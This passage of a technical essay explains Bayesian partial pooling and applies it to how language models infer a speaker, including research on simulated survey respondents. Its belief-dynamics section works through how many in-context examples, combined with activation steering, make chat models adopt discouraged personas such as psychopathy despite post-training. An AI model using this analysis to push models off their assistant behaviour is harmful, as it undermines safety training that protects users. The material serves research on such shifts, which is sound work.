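Suppose first that the trait is a measurement, such as sentence length. Each speaker has a true average θ, and across the population these averages follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ². One speaker's sentences vary around θ with variance σ², and a sample of n of them has mean ȳ. Bayes' rule then gives a normal posterior for θ with mean

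wȳ + (1 − w)μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n).

The weight w is the variance between speakers divided by the sum of that variance and the sampling variance of ȳ. Statisticians call the pull toward μ shrinkage. The other two methods are special cases of partial pooling, according to a tutorial from Stan, an open-source statistics project. No pooling corresponds to infinite variance between speakers, so w is 1, and complete pooling corresponds to zero variance, so w is 0.

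Hedging is a yes-or-no matter, so it needs a distribution over proportions. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has mean a/(a + b). After k hedged sentences out of n, the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), with mean

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

The numbers a and b act as counts of imaginary hedged and unhedged sentences, like the imaginary counts in the author-topic model. If the population follows Beta(2, 8), the estimate for the new speaker, who hedged 4 of 5 sentences, is (2 + 4)/(10 + 5) = 0.4. If the speaker hedges at the same rate over 50 sentences, the estimate rises to (2 + 40)/(10 + 50) = 0.7.

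| | After 4 of 5 | After 40 of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Partial pooling | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Complete pooling | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two formulas agree. In a Beta(2, 8) population, the variance of a single sentence around its speaker's own rate is on average ten times the variance between speakers, so w = n/(n + 10). That is 1/3 after five sentences and 5/6 after fifty. The uncertainty about the speaker's rate, measured as a standard deviation, is about 0.12 before the speaker says anything, still 0.12 after five sentences, and 0.06 after fifty. The first five sentences double the estimate without making it any more certain, because they are so unusual for this population.

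A hierarchical model also estimates the values 2 and 8 from the data. If speakers hedge at similar rates, the fitted a + b is large and each new speaker's estimate stays close to the mean. If their rates differ widely, a + b is small and a few sentences can move the estimate far from the mean.

### Eight schools and a county with two houses

The standard example of partial pooling comes from *Estimation in Parallel Randomized Experiments* (Rubin, 1981). Eight schools each ran a randomized experiment on coaching for the SAT, an American university entrance test. The table gives the results as reproduced in *Everything I need to know about Bayesian statistics, I learned in eight schools* (Phil Price, 2014). The last column shows the result of the normal formula, assuming that true effects have a mean of 8 points and a standard deviation of 5.

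| School | Observed effect | Standard error | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 15 | 10.0 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 8.0 |
| C | −3 | 16 | 7.0 |
| D | 7 | 11 | 7.8 |
| E | −1 | 9 | 5.9 |
| F | 1 | 11 | 6.8 |
| G | 18 | 10 | 10.0 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 8.3 |

Partial pooling estimates the effect of coaching at School A as 10, between the 28 its own experiment found and the 8 we would estimate if coaching worked equally well everywhere. A result of 28 looks implausible next to the other seven. A statistical test can't rule out that the effect was the same at every school, but the schools had different teachers and students. School G's estimate is also 10, despite its lower result, because its experiment was more precise.

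Rubin treated the standard deviation as unknown and averaged over its plausible values instead of fixing it at 5. According to Price, this also gives an estimate of about 10 for School A, with half the probability between 7 and 16, and most reasonable priors for the standard deviation give nearly the same answer.

Price used partial pooling to estimate levels of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. In Minnesota counties with more than 100 measurements, the typical level ranged from 83 to 136 becquerels per cubic metre. The highest typical level for any county was 500, but the survey had measured only two homes there. Groups with the least data tend to have the highest and lowest averages. A hierarchical model with a few additional predictors gave an estimate of 192, plus or minus 29, for the county with two measured homes.

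A commenter on Price's post objected that this is circular, since an estimate that uses our expectations will look reasonable to us. A co-author of the radon study replied that they had checked the model on held-out measurements. The commenter answered that the check covered only counties with more than 50 measurements, while counties with fewer need pooling most.

### Lower total error, but not for everyone

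Baseball gives a cleaner test, because the estimates can be checked against the rest of the season. In 1975 Efron and Morris used the early batting averages of 18 players to predict their later ones. A batting average is the share of a player's turns at bat, or "at-bats", that end in a hit. Each early average came from 45 at-bats. Roberto Clemente had the highest, .400, and the lowest was .156.

Stan's tutorial fits a hierarchical model to the same data and shrinks Clemente's estimate to .283. The total squared error against the players' averages over the rest of the season is 0.086 with no pooling, 0.028 with complete pooling and 0.027 with partial pooling. Almost all of the gain comes from moving toward the overall mean of .265, because 45 at-bats provide so little information about a player. But Clemente was exceptional and hit .346 for the rest of the season, which was closer to his raw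 average than to the partially pooled estimate. The raw average was also closer for three other players.

This fits a theorem that surprised statisticians in the 1950s. Suppose you measure p quantities once each, with independent normal errors of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement, and the expected total squared error is p. Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal*, proved that when p is at least 3, another estimator has a lower expected total whatever the true values are. James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, gave an explicit one. It multiplies every measurement by

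1 − (p − 2)/S,

where S is the sum of the squared measurements. If the true values are all zero, the expected total error falls from p to 2. With 18 quantities, that means 2 instead of 18. The gain gradually disappears as the true values move away from zero, but it never becomes a loss.

The formula is a form of partial pooling, even though it contains no population and the quantities need not be related. If the true values came from a normal population with mean 0 and variance τ², then (p − 2)/S would average 1/(1 + τ²). The multiplier would therefore average τ²/(1 + τ²), which is the weight w from earlier with a sampling variance of 1. The spread of the measurements indicates how much the quantities differ, and this sets the amount of shrinkage.

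The guarantee applies only to the total error. For any single quantity, shrinkage increases the expected error at some true values. Someone who forecasts thousands of speakers and cares about average accuracy should shrink, but this makes the forecasts worse for unusual speakers, as it did for Clemente.

### Which speakers belong in the same population

To defend the estimate for one particular speaker, and not just the total, you also need to assume that speakers are exchangeable. This means that, before reading anything they wrote, you would assign the same joint probabilities to their traits however you shuffled their names. The lecture notes *Chapter 5 Hierarchical Model* list exchangeability and the chosen form of the priors as the assumptions of a hierarchical model. Bruno de Finetti proved that if speakers are exchangeable, and would remain so however many more you added, you can treat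 them as independent draws from one unknown distribution.

Exchangeable speakers may differ greatly, as long as you have no information yet about who differs in which direction. Once you have that information, the population you pool toward changes. Suppose the new speaker is a lawyer, and lawyers' hedging rates follow Beta(5, 5), with a mean of 0.5. The same four hedges in five sentences now give an estimate of 9/15, or 0.6, where the general population gave 0.4. Price's additional predictors likewise changed what each county's estimate was pooled toward. The same reasoning applies one level down, to one person's habits in different contexts.

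With little text, the choice of population can matter as much as the text. This choice is also how stereotypes enter the estimate. If the speaker sounds like a lawyer but isn't one, or if the figures for lawyers are wrong, the estimate moves toward the wrong mean, and correcting it takes many sentences.

### What serves as the population in a network

A language model has to learn the population distribution of speakers from its training text, because nobody specifies it in advance. It could learn only the speakers in that text, in which case its prediction for a new speaker is always a blend of its predictions for old ones. Or it could learn the wider distribution that those speakers came from, which also includes people unlike any of them. Xie and colleagues' theorem does not cover the second case, because it assumes that the concept behind the prompt also appeared in pretraining.

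Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden set of eight coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. A small Transformer read up to 16 noisy input-output examples from one task and predicted the next output. Raventós and colleagues varied the number of different tasks in pretraining and compared the network with two ideal forecasters. One averages over the exact list of pretraining tasks, weighting each by how well it fits the examples. The other assumes that tasks come from the full normal distribution, so it makes its predictions by ridge regression, which applies the shrinkage formula to several coefficients at once, with zero as the population mean.

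With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the networks behaved as if they had the list of those tasks, and did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, their predictions moved toward those of ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks brought a network's predictions closer to those based on the list. Above it, more training brought them closer to ridge regression, and the network solved new tasks about as well as the ideal forecaster.

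The networks above the threshold were less accurate on their own training tasks than they would have been if they had predicted from the list, so Raventós and colleagues called this behaviour non-Bayesian. They also found that the networks did better on new tasks than a blurred version of the list, even with the best possible amount of blur, so the networks had not simply learned a blurred list. The threshold roughly doubled each time the number of coefficients doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. This is encouraging for any comparison with speakers, who differ in far more than eight ways.

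In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) asked why a network would settle on one of these two strategies, which they call the memorizing and the generalizing predictor. In the simplest of their three settings, each training sequence consists of balls drawn from one of D urns, and the network predicts the type of the next ball. With eight types of ball, the generalizing predictor gives type k the probability (nₖ + 1)/(n + 8), where nₖ of the n balls so far were of that type. This is the hedging formula again, with one imaginary ball of each type. The memorizing predictor averages over the D training urns.

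Wurgaft and colleagues model training itself as Bayesian inference about which predictor to use. After N training steps, the log odds in favour of memorizing are

γN^(1−α) ΔL − log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β).

ΔL is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training data. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which Wurgaft and colleagues estimate by compressing the code and data each one needs. A memorizing predictor must store every urn, so its complexity grows with D. Early in training, the complexity term outweighs the loss term, so the network generalizes. The loss term grows with N, so the network may later switch to memorizing. The switch takes longer when there are more urns.

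The network's forecast should then be an average of the two predictors, weighted by these odds. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ for each setting, across 11 training runs. The formula matched the networks' outputs closely, explaining 97% of the variance in regression and giving a rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. As it predicted, the time to switch grew more than proportionally with the number of urns, although the last two switches deviated from the predicted curve. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorized more.

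Raventós and colleagues found that networks with very diverse training keep getting closer to the generalizing predictor, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues found that they slowly drift back toward memorizing. The two papers also disagree about what counts as "Bayesian". For Wurgaft and colleagues, generalizing is Bayesian if the prior favours simple predictors, even when it doesn't minimise training loss. That is a fair point, but it makes the label easier to apply, so the formula's successful predictions are better evidence than the label.

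By analogy, a language model may hold something like a list entry for a famous novelist and rely on a smoother distribution for an unknown forum user. That would fit Desai and colleagues' finding that models recognise familiar authors far more often than unfamiliar ones. But Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to count the "tasks" in web text, so no one can say which side of the threshold a real model is on. It is a separate question whether familiar and new tasks look different in a network's activations.

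### Do simulated people come out too average?

Researchers now use language models to stand in for survey respondents and for the users of other software. Kang and colleagues complained that chat models' answers vary too little in this role. Partial pooling alone would cause some of this lack of variation. In the baseball data, the pooled estimates are more accurate than the raw averages, but they range only from .250 to .283, while the players' later averages range from .200 to .346.

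In the normal model, the pooled estimates have a variance of wτ² across speakers, which is smaller than the true variance τ². The same is true of hedging, where the pooled estimates after five sentences each have a standard deviation of 0.07 across speakers whose true rates have a standard deviation of 0.12. The remaining uncertainty about each speaker has an average variance of (1 − w)τ². A simulator restores this variance, bringing the total to τ², if it draws a possible speaker from the posterior instead of using the pooled estimate, which is the posterior mean. A good simulator would therefore produce a population as varied as the real one, however little text it had from each person, though it would be wrong about many of the individuals.

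Shrinkage can explain why a model's best guesses are too similar, but not why its samples are. If shrinkage is the cause, the flattening should fade as the model gets more text from the person, and it should appear in both a base model and a chat model if they start from the same population and text.

The last prediction seems to fail. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, compared base models with chat models on several collections of human conversations. The base models better predicted what people would say next, followed the structure of human dialogue more closely, and kept more of its variety in wording and meaning. Kang attributes the difference to post-training suppressing the ambiguity and breadth of real users.

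This is probably right, since a lack of evidence about the speaker would affect both kinds of model. But Kang also criticises instructing a chat model to play a user, so the instruction may cause part of the effect. A more decisive experiment would give 5, 50 and 500 sentences from the same people to a base model and its chat version, using the same prompt, and measure accuracy and spread at each length.

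### A list of personas as the prior

*Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) represents the population as an explicit list of personas. These are profiles of 2,058 real Americans, each of whom had answered more than 500 questions in an earlier study. For every persona and every new survey question, GPT-5-mini estimates the probability of each of the four possible answers. A new respondent's persona is then a latent variable with 2,058 possible values, and the inference works as it did for the forum post, with personas in place of the physicist and the layperson. The prior weights come from about 70,000 other respondents. Wang and colleagues repeatedly compute how well each persona fits each of these people, relative to the other personas, and set its prior weight to its average share of the fit.

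They tested the method on 17,692 people from an international survey of values, predicting each person's answers to five questions from their answers to up to 86 others. They compared it with computerized adaptive testing, the conventional method, which describes a person by one to three numerical traits and needs many earlier answers to every question. The table gives the average log loss in natural logarithms. Lower is better, and assigning equal probabilities to all four answers would score 1.386. The last row gives the best result from four conventional models in each column.

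| Method | 5 questions | 20 questions | 50 questions | 86 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, each question chosen in light of earlier answers | 1.019 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Personas, the same questions for everyone | 1.039 | 0.977 | 0.988 | 0.998 |
| Best conventional test | 1.044 | 1.015 | 1.011 | 1.005 |

The personas do best throughout, by a small margin. In the second row, the forecasts get worse after 20 questions. More data about a person should not hurt, and it did not when Wang and colleagues simulated respondents from the personas themselves. But real respondents are not on the list of personas. A Beta prior allows every possible hedging rate, so with enough sentences the estimate reaches the speaker's own. With a finite list, the posterior instead settles on whichever personas fit least badly once there are enough answers. The memorizing predictor has the same weakness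 on new cases. Wang and colleagues point out that choosing each question based on earlier answers can make the forecasts worse, because it refines a guess that may already be wrong.

Their further tests, on a sample of 10,000 people, are also relevant to flattening. In one, they asked GPT-5-mini for each persona's single most likely answer and gave the other answers a combined 10% chance. This raised the log loss after 86 questions from 0.979 to 1.472, which is worse than assigning equal probabilities. In another, they adjusted the original probabilities, and the loss rose to 1.069 when they made them more even and to 1.085 when they made them more extreme. So the probabilities the model reported were not badly overconfident.

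Post-training evidently did not erase GPT-5-mini's information about how much people's answers vary. Researchers lose much of that information when they record only one answer per persona. Some of the flattening in simulated surveys may therefore come from how researchers ask, and they could reduce it without changing the model.

The profiles seem to add less individual detail than their number suggests. When Wang and colleagues merged them into 200 prototypes, the forecasts were just as good, and with 50 they were nearly as good. The method may mostly identify what kind of person is answering.

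### Life stories as individual data

One way to help the model estimate an individual rather than a type of person is to give it more text about them. A demographic label, such as "a 45-year-old Republican from Ohio", only narrows the population, which changes μ in the formula. A life story also contains the person's circumstances, values and way of speaking, so it raises n.

Kang gets such stories by asking base models open questions like "Tell me about yourself". Each story implies probabilities for its author's age, income and other traits. To simulate a survey, Kang pairs every real respondent with every story and scores each pair by multiplying the probabilities that the story's author has each of the respondent's traits. Kang then picks the matches with the highest scores. The base model reads each matched story and answers the survey as the story's author.

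On Pew Research Center surveys, this method matched the real distribution of opinions more closely than earlier ways of describing a persona, including for under-represented groups, and gave more consistent answers. For a harder test, Kang used longer, interview-style stories and a chat model to filter out flawed drafts. The simulated partisans reproduced some typical human errors, such as exaggerated beliefs about how the other party sees their own.

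But the stories are invented, so apart from the matched traits, they hold no information about the real respondent and can't improve the forecast for that respondent much. Each story commits the model to one person from the population, which restores the missing variance. This would explain why Kang's successes concern the opinions of whole groups. To predict a particular person better, the model needs text from that person.

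## Calculating how fast text in the context changes the inferred speaker

A chat model begins a conversation as the Assistant, but a long run of examples in the context can change that. If the context shows someone agreeing with one selfish statement after another, the model will eventually answer the next question as a selfish person would. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many examples this takes. The formula tracks the log odds between two hypotheses about the speaker, as in the forum post, and has four constants that researchers estimate from a model's behaviour.

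### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Call the persona in the examples c, and every other way of answering c′. After a context x, Bayes' rule gives

log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)].

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, b. It is well below zero for a persona that post-training has discouraged.

The second term is the evidence. Each example is a yes-or-no question with an answer, and Bigelow and colleagues assume that each answer that contradicts a hypothesis lowers its log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All the answers in the context match the persona, so only the log-likelihood of c′ falls, by the same amount with each example. The evidence from N examples would therefore be proportional to N.

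Real models respond more slowly than that. Earlier studies of long contexts found that the log loss on the n-th example falls toward a floor roughly as a power of n: L(n) ≈ L(∞) + A/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. Adding up A/n^α over N examples gives about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α). Bigelow and colleagues replace the linear term with this sum and write γ for A/(1−α), so the evidence becomes γN^(1−α). The exponent comes from observing models, not from Bayes' rule. The same power appeared in Wurgaft and colleagues' formula for training, where N was the number of training steps.

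The last term covers activation steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activations. Here the direction d is the average difference between activations for answers that match the persona and activations for answers that don't. Suppose the log odds depend linearly on how far the activations point along d. Then adding d with strength m changes the log odds by a·m, whatever the context, where a is proportional to the squared length of d. The full formula is

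log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α).

The steering term does not depend on N, so Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change to the prior. The probability of the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)), which traces an S-shaped curve. It passes one half at the crossover point, where the log odds are zero:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

### How many examples it takes

Suppose b = −6.9 in natural logarithms, which means prior odds of about 1 to 1,000 on the persona. Let γ = 1.386, the logarithm of 4, so the first example quadruples the odds. If evidence adds linearly (α = 0), every later example quadruples them too, and N* = 6.9/1.386, or about 5. If α = 0.5, N* is the square of that ratio, or about 25. If steering also adds 2 to the log odds, N* is (4.9/1.386)², or about 12.

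| Examples in the context | Probability of persona, α = 0 | Probability of persona, α = 0.5 | Probability of persona, α = 0.5 with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| 25 | over 0.999 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 50 | over 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

When α = 0.5, the twenty-fifth example multiplies the odds by only 1.15. The change in behaviour can still look sudden, because most of the change in probability happens while the log odds are in a narrow band around zero. Someone who tested this model with ten examples would see the persona's answer 7% of the time and might conclude that examples have little effect.

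Sublinear evidence also makes N* much more sensitive to the prior. If further training made the persona ten times less likely at the start, N* would rise by fewer than two examples in the linear model, but from 25 to 44 with α = 0.5. In both cases, a long enough context would still offset the lower prior.

### Why evidence might count less than linearly

One possible reason for the diminishing returns is that the alternative c′ covers everyone who lacks the persona, and some of these people resemble it more than others. Suppose 95% of them would give the persona's answer 25% of the time, and the other 5% would give it 80% of the time. The first matching answer multiplies the odds on the persona by 3.6. By the sixth, nearly all the weight within c′ is on people who resemble the persona, and another match multiplies the odds by only 1.3. If the alternatives' rates were spread evenly between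 0 and 1, the evidence from N matches would grow only as log(N + 1). A hierarchical model with a varied population therefore predicts diminishing returns even when its inference is exactly Bayesian.

Another possible reason is that models give less weight to older text. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, asked language models to track dice and other random sources whose probabilities changed over time. The models' updates resembled Bayesian ones, but a filter that gradually discounts older evidence described them better, with a discount rate that varied between models. Discounting makes sense when the source can change, as it can in a conversation with several speakers. But it gives a different curve from the power law. If each new example cut the weight of all earlier ones by a quarter, their total weight could never exceed that of four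 new examples. The persona in the worked example needs the weight of five, so it would never take over, however long the context.

Researchers could test whether the cause is forgetting or a varied population by placing the same examples early or late in a long context. Their position should matter only if the cause is forgetting.

### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 statements, each written around one persona. Three cover psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and the other two cover moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The model has to say whether each statement is something it would say. The persona would answer "yes" to half of them and "no" to the rest, so a model can't match the persona by always giving the same answer.

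The contexts contained up to 128 answered questions. For each of 25 context lengths and 29 steering strengths, Bigelow and colleagues averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random contexts. They then fitted the four constants to these 725 averages, separately for each persona and model. To test the predictions, they repeatedly left out the averages for about three neighbouring steering strengths and predicted them from the rest.

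| Model | Correlation with held-out behaviour | Correlation for crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The much larger Llama-3.1-70B also gave a correlation of 0.98 and took on the personas after only a few examples. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tends to express, such as an interest in science.

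The result for crossover points is the most useful, since a high correlation over the whole grid is easier to achieve. Most of the averages vary between nearly 0 and nearly 1, so many S-shaped curves would correlate well with them. The test held out steering strengths but never context lengths. It therefore shows that the formula can predict results at a missing steering strength from results at neighbouring ones, but not that it can predict what a model will do after a hundred examples from measurements on ten.

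Averaging also hides some of the model's behaviour. A smooth average could come from a model that shifts gradually in every context or one that switches abruptly at a different point in each. Bigelow and colleagues say their formula fits averages better than raw data, so N* is not a reliable warning for any single conversation.

The steering term works only within a limited range. For Llama-3.1-8B, the log odds changed roughly in line with steering strength up to about 3 in either direction for the first three personas, but only up to 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Much stronger steering moved the answers toward an even split between "yes" and "no", even after many examples of the persona. Steering had no clear effect in one small model, Phi-4-mini. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such a model may represent the persona non-linearly or barely at all, or that their method may have failed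 to find the right direction.

The formula also compares only two hypotheses, although a real context can make several speakers more or less likely at once. *Stories in Space* (2026) tracks many concepts through a story and finds that steering toward sadness also changes the model's belief in anger. With more than two personas, each step along d could likewise change several log odds together, and a single N* would not describe the result.

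### Other curves fit too

A good fit shows that a formula describes behaviour, not that the network represents several speakers and reweights them by Bayes' rule. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) illustrate this difference in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, where they also derived a curve from Bayes' rule and compared it with curves not derived from it.

In their simplest version, one source of text generates the examples, and another stands for the alternatives. The first has prior ρ₊ and gives its own examples probability P₊, while the other has prior ρ₋ and gives them probability P₋. After n examples, the probability of the next one is

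[ρ₊P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋P₋^(Kn)].

This is the posterior predictive from the forum post, with one addition. The constant K is the number of Bayesian updates that one example is worth, since a long or informative example may deserve more than one. In log odds the law is

log(ρ₊/ρ₋) + Kn·log(P₊/P₋),

which is a straight line in n. So Arora and colleagues have evidence adding linearly, while Bigelow and colleagues have it adding sublinearly, and both call their formula Bayesian.

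Arora and colleagues fitted their Bayesian law and three alternatives to seven chat models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. The tasks included reasoning questions and three persona questionnaires. The average error, as a fraction of the mean probability, was between 0.160 and 0.168 for all four curves, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. A plain logistic curve did slightly better than the Bayesian law. Arora and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is compatible with a Bayesian reading but that they have not proved it.

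Their evidence from small networks is stronger. They trained these networks on Xie and colleagues' artificial documents, which come from five equally common sources. The fitted priors were roughly equal, as they should be, and K rose with the length of the examples. When they fitted each curve to only the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best rival. Recovering a known prior is a harder test than fitting a curve, but it requires artificial data.

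The fitted constants can still be useful. Comparing the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Arora and colleagues found that post-training lowered the prior on undesirable behaviours, but that the posterior still approached certainty after enough examples. In the belief-dynamics formula, post-training had mainly changed b. In their experiments on small networks, however, a method that trains on preferred and rejected outputs also changed how well the networks predicted each source, including the preferred one.

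### Forecasts that drift as the model writes

The martingale property gives a test that does not depend on the shape of a curve. Suppose a forecaster has a uniform prior over a coin's bias and has seen three heads in four tosses. The forecast for heads is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 2/3. The forecaster simulates the next toss using this forecast and updates on the result. The forecast rises to 5/7 with probability 2/3 and falls to 4/7 with probability 1/3. The average is still 2/3, because a simulated toss adds no information about the coin.

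A language model's output becomes part of its context, so if its forecasts violate the property, the model could drift toward a different speaker just by continuing to write, without any new information from the user.

In 2024, Falck and colleagues gave models from the GPT-3 to GPT-4 era the results of 50 coin tosses and had them generate more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian forecaster, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures from that range were more common over 100 tosses. When the data were numbers from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the Bayesian range.

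The longer runs are weaker evidence than they look because, as Falck and colleagues point out, a small chance of a lapse at each step adds up. With a 1% chance per toss, a run of 25 would contain a lapse 22% of the time, and a run of 100 would contain one 63% of the time. The researchers therefore relied mainly on short runs. They also measured how fast the models' uncertainty shrank as the number of observed tosses grew. In Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 it shrank more slowly than it should, as one would expect if evidence counts less than linearly.

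In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the test with ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coins. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in the context. Its probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was much smaller when the context began with a few answers the model had given independently.

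A forecast that has stopped changing may still be inaccurate. On one benchmark of commonsense questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly, but the distribution it settled into after repeated answering was right only 50% of the time. Starting with five independent answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient.

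Even a program that only copies past frequencies can pass the test. Suppose a program records k heads in n tosses and forecasts heads with probability k/n. If it draws the next toss from this forecast and updates, the average new forecast is still k/n, even though the program has no prior and no hypotheses about the coin. A language model that repeated its earlier answers in proportion to how often it had given them would look just as coherent.

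The other violation is sensitivity to the order of examples. Chlon and colleagues prove that averaging a model's forecasts over different orders of the same examples gives a forecast at least as close to the Bayesian one as the individual forecasts typically are. In the belief-dynamics experiments, Bigelow and colleagues fitted averages over many random contexts, so some of the good fit may come from the averaging.

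### The same answer with different evidence behind it

A posterior determines both a forecast and how much that forecast should change when new evidence arrives. For example, the forecast probability that a coin lands heads is 0.5 after either one head in two tosses or twenty in forty, but a further run of heads should raise the first forecast much more than the second.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave nine models either a written record of a coin's tosses or a summary such as "32 heads and 32 tails". They then added 16 new tosses and calculated how many tosses the earlier information counted as. For an ideal observer, a record of 64 tosses and its summary each count as 64. Across the nine models, the record counted as between 20 and 53 tosses, and the summary as between 9 and 151.

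Larger models, up to 397 billion parameters, did no better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that larger and more capable models update more consistently with Bayes' rule. The two results are compatible because a model can update its probabilities consistently and still misjudge how much evidence supports them.

Small layout changes also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B's forecast for the next toss responded to the 16 new tosses when they were on a new line, but not when they continued the line of the old record. The wording of the question changed the weights too. The constants γ and α in the belief-dynamics formula are therefore probably specific to the prompt format, and a researcher who presents the same examples differently should expect to refit both constants.

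Li and colleagues propose that these models make a fresh estimate for each answer from the text the network attends to, rather than keeping a running count of the evidence. They tested this by blocking Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses when it answered. The network had already processed the later tosses with access to the blocked ones, so if it had passed a running posterior forward, blocking should have had little effect. But the blocked tosses kept only 34% of their influence on the forecast and 29% of their weight against new evidence.

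Steering gave a similar result in two of the three models where it could be tested. The researchers added a direction to the activations once, at the end of a record, so that the model forecast as if the record had contained more heads. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, 16 new tosses almost eliminated the change in forecast, whereas a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In Qwen3.8-27B, which replaces most of its attention layers with a recurrent memory, the change lasted about as well as a belief from real tosses. The formula's constant a·m fits steering applied throughout the text, as Bigelow and colleagues did, but not steering applied only once.

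Models do much better when they can write out their reasoning. With reasoning, three of the models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, even when they had miscounted. The record and the summary were then each worth between 58 and 67 tosses. Filbry and colleagues also found gains from reasoning. Without it, recent models in their tests often picked the most likely hypothesis but gave it too much or too little probability. A model that can apply Bayes' rule in writing does not necessarily apply it when predicting the next token without written reasoning.

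Coins are very different from personas, but a similar effect might occur with speakers. A one-line description of a character and a hundred lines of that character's speech might produce the same answer to the next question, but they could still differ greatly in how long the character lasts once the conversation starts to suggest a different speaker. A researcher could test this by matching the two contexts on their first answer, then adding the same contrary examples to both.

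### Inference or copying?

Critics of the Bayesian account offer the simpler explanation that models find similar text earlier in the context and repeat what came next. Induction heads do this. A network that copies this way would respond to more and more examples without representing what produced them.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) used random walks to try to separate the two explanations. They arranged 16 words in a four-by-four grid or in a ring, and generated text by stepping at random from a word to one of its neighbours. Llama-3.1-8B read such a sequence and predicted the next word. It could succeed by working out the overall layout, or just by remembering which words had followed which. The researchers mixed stretches from a grid and a ring in varying proportions to give the model competing evidence about the layout.

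Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted a version of the belief-dynamics formula to the model's accuracy, in which b is lower for layouts that take longer to describe. The grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16, so the grid needs 96 bits and the ring 64. The fitted b was lower for the grid, and they argue that copying would not produce this bias. But with only two layouts, any other cause of a lower b on the grid would look like a penalty for complexity, and the layouts also differ in how many neighbours a word has and how often a walk returns to it. Adding a third and fourth layout would make this a much better test.

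Kowalyshyn and colleagues also looked for the layouts inside the network. When the text was half grid and half ring, the average activations for the 16 words showed both shapes at once, along separate directions. They argue that a copier would show a single blend instead. However, the activations matched the layout slightly less closely as the context grew. The measure of this match rose from 0.785 to 0.828, and lower values mean a closer match.

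Their interventions show that this information affects the predictions. They took the activations at the last word of a text about one layout and put them into the same position in a text about the other. In the late layers, this transferred nearly the whole preference for the first layout. It also raised the probability of word pairs that did not occur in the second text. This does not rule out copying, because the network could have learned those pairs by copying from the first text.

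Steering is more informative because it uses one direction, averaged over many other texts. Adding the average difference between grid and ring recovered 45% of the preference for the grid, while random directions of the same length had almost no effect. Steering was much less effective for individual word pairs that had not appeared in the text. We would expect roughly this result if the network has a general signal for the layout but also depends on pairs that have appeared. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying work together, which seems the best reading of the evidence so far.

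The results on persona questionnaires are harder to explain as the model copying single words. The persona answers "yes" to half the statements, so the previous answer doesn't predict the next one, and the model has to relate each answer to what the statement means. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* also finds that a chat model's activations move toward a persona's characteristic direction as statements by that persona accumulate.

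But a model might learn a rule from the questionnaires instead of inferring a persona. Before it sees any examples, Llama-3.1-8B rejects most of what the psychopathic persona would say, so the rule "give the opposite of your usual answer" would match the persona almost as well as an inferred psychopath would. Bigelow and colleagues also ran a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn scrambled labels for the mood of financial news. The same formula predicted its behaviour with a correlation of 0.96. We can't determine from the rate at which answers change whether a model has inferred a person or a rule, since both would give the same curve.

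## Checking whether the text can identify the speaker

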